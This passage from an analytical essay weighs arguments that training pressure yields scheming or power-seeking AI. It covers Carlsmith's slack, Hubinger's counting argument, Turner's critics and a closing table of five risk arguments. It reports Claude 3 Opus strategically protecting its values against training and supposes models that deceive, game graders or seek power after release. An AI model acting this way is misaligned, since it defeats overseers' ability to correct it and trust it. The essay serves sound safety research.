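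Carlsmith pointed out that his report treats the question separately, as a question of slack, which is how far a model can fall short of the best possible score without training correcting it. More slack leaves more room for models with imperfect strategies, including honest ones. But less slack doesn't necessarily favour schemers, because a schemer uses some of its computation to work out that it should behave well, while an honest model can use that computation for the task.

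Hubinger does not infer a scheming model from training pressure alone. But his argument depends on a comparison between kinds of network that nobody has measured in general, and the well-supported claim that training favours high scores is not evidence for that comparison. Researchers have seen Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, act strategically to protect its values in some contexts, so scheming in a broad sense is possible in current models. Those values concerned animal welfare and avoiding harm, which suggests that its earlier training mattered a good deal. They were not a random draw from the enormous set of goals that the counting argument describes.

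### Does the slide matter?

There is a good case that moving from a claim about training to a claim about the model is harmless in practice. Companies now select models for success on long, difficult tasks, and fixed habits can't cover every situation that comes up in them. Selection for good results should therefore favour models that predict the consequences of their actions and change course when something goes wrong. If so, "training optimizes hard for success" and "the model plans toward success" will usually be true together, and a writer who moves from the first to the second has only left out a step.

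One of Turner's critics argued that in the long run we will almost inevitably end up with AIs that fit the description of goal-directed optimizers, even if current networks fit it poorly. The critic's best guess was that a mature intelligence would pursue goals in a stable way. Turner agreed that AI can become an autonomous planner over long periods, especially if developers train it to be one, but he did not think such a planner had to behave like the single-minded maximizer of older theories.

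That disagreement is why the omitted step matters. Planning ability doesn't determine what the model plans toward. A model could use the same ability to follow its user's instructions, to please a grader, or to gain power after its release. Selecting a model for success on a task gives much better evidence that it is competent than that it has any particular one of these aims, and the most serious risk arguments depend on the aims.

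The omitted step also determines what developers should do, so a writer who attributes every case to "optimization pressure" may identify a real danger but recommend the wrong remedy. If a flawed test is producing bad code, developers need to repair the test or optimize less hard against it. If a frozen model has learned to deceive, repairing the test won't remove the deception from its weights. If the danger comes from a scaffold that searches through thousands of plans, limiting the search may help even with the same model.

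The five arguments differ in how much they lose if one rejects the slide:

| Argument | Optimization in the premises | Optimization the conclusion needs | Connecting premise | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proxy | Training, filtering or prompt revision | The same process | The score's errors favour behaviour within reach | Strong for bad outputs; weaker for catastrophe |
| Power-seeking | An optimal or retargetable decision-maker | A trained agent choosing means to its goals | Training produces competent goals for which keeping power is useful | Proved under strong assumptions; plausible for capable planners |
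| Inner misalignment | Training across varied tasks | A search inside the model with a different objective | Training favours search and leaves its objective underdetermined | Examples of each part in small systems; frequency unknown |
| Evolution and the sharp left turn | Natural selection and learning within a lifetime | A trained AI, perhaps one that keeps learning | AI development divides optimization in a similar way | Good as an existence proof; weak as a forecast |
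| Scheming and counting | Training for high scores | A model that plans beyond training and conceals its aims | Among high-scoring networks, learning favours schemers | Some cases of strategic behaviour; the general comparison is unmeasured |
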